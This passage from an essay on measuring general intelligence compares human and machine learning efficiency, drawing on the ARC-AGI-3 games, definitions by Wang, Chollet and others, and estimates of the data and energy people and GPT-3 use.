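The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but an action count also includes the moves a player makes after learning the rules. Suppose a person discovers the rules in 6 moves and then takes 24 to reach the exit, while a machine takes 12 moves to discover the rules and 10 to reach the exit. The machine finishes in 22 moves and the person in 30, although the machine learned more slowly. Astra wrote down objects, coordinates and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, so good planning may explain part of its lead.

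Researchers also disagree about what holds models back. ARC Prize meant the games to test reasoning rather than perception. It points out that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game when researchers gave it a custom harness, which suggests that the model could read the grid well enough. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims the opposite in its subtitle, that perception, not planning, governs the test. This is Macphail's problem again, because a system that perceives the grid poorly will look like a slow learner.

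ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and its games cover a small part of that range. They have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard afterwards. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

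The games partly address Jaeger's complaint that machines work only on problems someone else has defined. To play well, a model has to find out which of 4,096 cells matter and what the aim is, but a designer chose that aim. ARC Prize calls the ability to find it "goal-setting", yet the prompt it published at launch gives winning as the model's goal. The model has to discover what winning involves, but it does not decide whether to play.

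### Adapting with limited means

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has limited computing power, must respond in time, and must stay open to questions it doesn't yet know how to answer. On this view, Deep Blue showed no intelligence when it looked up an endgame in its database, because the answer was already stored there.

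Every animal lives under these conditions, but Wang doesn't require a system to be alive. Goldfeder and colleagues cite him for the point that a definition centred on humans leaves out other possible kinds of intelligence. His definition describes a way of working and doesn't by itself supply a score, so a person and a machine could both meet it without our knowing which is more intelligent.

Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also understands intelligence as adaptation. He describes AGI as an artificial scientist, which has to decide which experiments are worth doing as well as interpret their results. This is a demanding target, since few people are scientists, but it has the advantage that nobody can train a machine on the answers to questions science hasn't yet settled. Bennett also takes energy into account, and thinks the main obstacles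 to AGI are now how much data and energy machines need to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as an alternative to AGI. They define it as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his advice to measure progress against people, because a machine can surpass human skill by playing against itself or practising in simulations. Their definition still requires measuring people, though, to know when a machine has exceeded them.

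Speed also needs a unit. Suppose a program reaches a certain standard at chess by playing a million games against itself overnight, and a person reaches the same standard by playing a thousand games in a year. The program learned in less time but needed a thousand times as many games. Goldfeder and colleagues ask for speed under realistic limits on resources, but don't choose between these measures. They describe testing skills one at a time as endless, but anyone who measures adaptation still has to choose some new tasks to time. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

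### What to count

All these measures depend on what a learner uses, so the incommensurability argument comes up again here. A person starts a new task with a brain and body that evolution shaped, while a language model starts after training on more text than anyone could read. If no single unit could measure both starting points, P4 would be true of learning even though it is false of test scores.

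Chollet's formula measures priors and experience in a common unit, as shares of the information needed for a solution, whether that information came from genes, school or training text. But he accepts that measuring all of a system's priors would be impractical, so in practice people have to count something easier. He advises testers to compare only systems with similar priors.

These definitions must also specify which part of a system's past counts as experience. In Chollet's example of a neural network trained to play a game, the learner is the training method and the finished network is its product. If a language model is a product in this sense, its training text was experience. But a finished model can also learn a new game, as Astra did, and then the same text is part of its priors. An adult's schooling could likewise be counted as either experience or priors.

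What people inherit from evolution is the hardest thing to count. Chollet thinks evolution passes on information slowly and in small amounts, and only facts that stay true for a very long time, so he expects people's innate knowledge to be modest and mostly shared with other primates. The genome's size is consistent with this, since its roughly three billion base pairs can hold at most about 800 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. But natural selection took countless lives and deaths to produce that genome, so the inheritance looks enormous if those trials are counted instead of the information stored.

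Even without evolution, published estimates rank people and machines differently depending on what they cover. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a convenient example because figures exist for both its training text and its energy use:

| What is counted | Person | GPT-3 | Which used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 24 to 84 million by age 12 | About 225 billion | Person |
| Bytes, including sight | About 115 trillion by age 4 | About 1.2 trillion | GPT-3 |
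| Energy | About 3.5 megawatt-hours by age 20 | 1,287 megawatt-hours | Person |
| Training energy per user, with a million users | About 3.5 megawatt-hours | About 1.3 kilowatt-hours | GPT-3 |

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, cite estimates that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, each roughly three-quarters of a word or four bytes long. By this measure, it needed thousands of times more language than a child.

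If sight is counted, a four-year-old has taken in nearly a hundred times as much data as GPT-3's training text contained. This follows from LeCun's estimate, given in talks, that she has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the two million fibres of her optic nerves each carry around one byte a second. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 trillion bytes. However, LeCun's estimate counts all visual input equally, though much of what a child sees is repetitive, and Chollet's measure would discount whatever told her nothing new.

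The energy figures are based on a brain's consumption of about 20 watts and an estimate by Patterson and colleagues (2021) of the energy used to train GPT-3. The brain's figure covers everything it did in those twenty years, including keeping the body alive. A company can also train a model once and copy it for many users, while every child has to learn to read for herself. Dividing the training energy among a million users gives a small amount per person, but that amount leaves out the energy the model uses to answer them.

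The ranking can also change within a single game, because Astra does better than people when measured by actions but worse when measured by money. ARC Prize says Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. The human participants were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Neither figure measures thinking, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning between moves as an action, however long it goes on.

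ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a participant's brain used in each game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This figure is not comparable with Astra's $340, which covers chips and buildings as well as power. A fair comparison of energy use would require knowing how much electricity Astra used.

People and machines can still be compared, since every row of the table gives both a number in the same unit. But we lack a reason to treat any one row as the measure of efficiency, which is the same problem of choosing weights that affected test scores. Someone worried about the climate will look at energy, while someone building a program for a language with few written texts will look at words.

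### Why people learn from so little

Thomas Griffiths, who works on psychology and computer science, doubts that people and machines face the same learning problem. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that three limits have shaped human intelligence. People have limited time, so they have to learn from a few examples. Someone who had to eat a thousand poisonous mushrooms to learn to recognise one would die first. People also have limited computing power, which they can't increase by adding more brain, so they break large problems into smaller ones. Finally, they can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so they rely on language and teaching, and knowledge builds up over generations.

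Much of this does not apply to machines. Developers can give a model many lifetimes of data, add processors and copy what one machine has learned to another without loss. If Griffiths is right, humans learn from a few examples because they have limited data, and a machine may do this badly simply because it has had less need to.

This is a good reason not to treat learning from few examples as the essence of intelligence. A company that can put a driving program through a billion simulated miles gains little by making it learn from a hundred. But sometimes data is scarce for every learner. When a new disease has affected only thirty people, more computing power can't supply more cases, so a doctor and a machine both have to learn from the same thirty. We can then compare them by how well they treat the next patient. The limits Griffiths describes explain why people and machines have different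 strengths, but both can still succeed or fail in the same respects.

### Starting the count at a new task

The case of the thirty patients suggests a way to avoid counting past experience. A tester can give a person and a machine the same small amount of practice on a new task and record how much each learns. Chollet recommends this approach for an ideal test, which should require no more practice than a person could manage and use tasks that neither the test-taker nor its developers have seen. ARC-AGI-3 also takes this approach, counting a player's actions from first contact with each game.

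Similarly, an employer can give two new workers a week's trial to find out which of them learns the job sooner, without adding up their schooling or deciding how much of their talent they inherited. She can still use the trial if one worker is a machine, provided she also specifies the tools, the working hours and how much she is willing to spend.

Prior experience still affects how fast a system learns a new task. Someone who has kept accounts for years will learn a new accounting program quickly, whether or not she is a quick learner in general. Gemini 3's knowledge of the ARC colours shows that a supposedly new task can be familiar to a model. People who have played video games also come to ARC-AGI-3 expecting levels, obstacles and an exit. ARC Prize tries to limit the effect of experience by avoiding existing games and making its private games unlike its public ones, but it can't give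 a person and a machine the same history.

So a fixed budget measures how fast the person and the machine each learn from the start of the trial, given everything that came before it. That is enough for the employer and for anyone forecasting how quickly machines will take on unfamiliar work. But it doesn't show whether the person or the machine has made better use of its whole past, because two learners who perform equally well at the end of the trial may have started with very different advantages.
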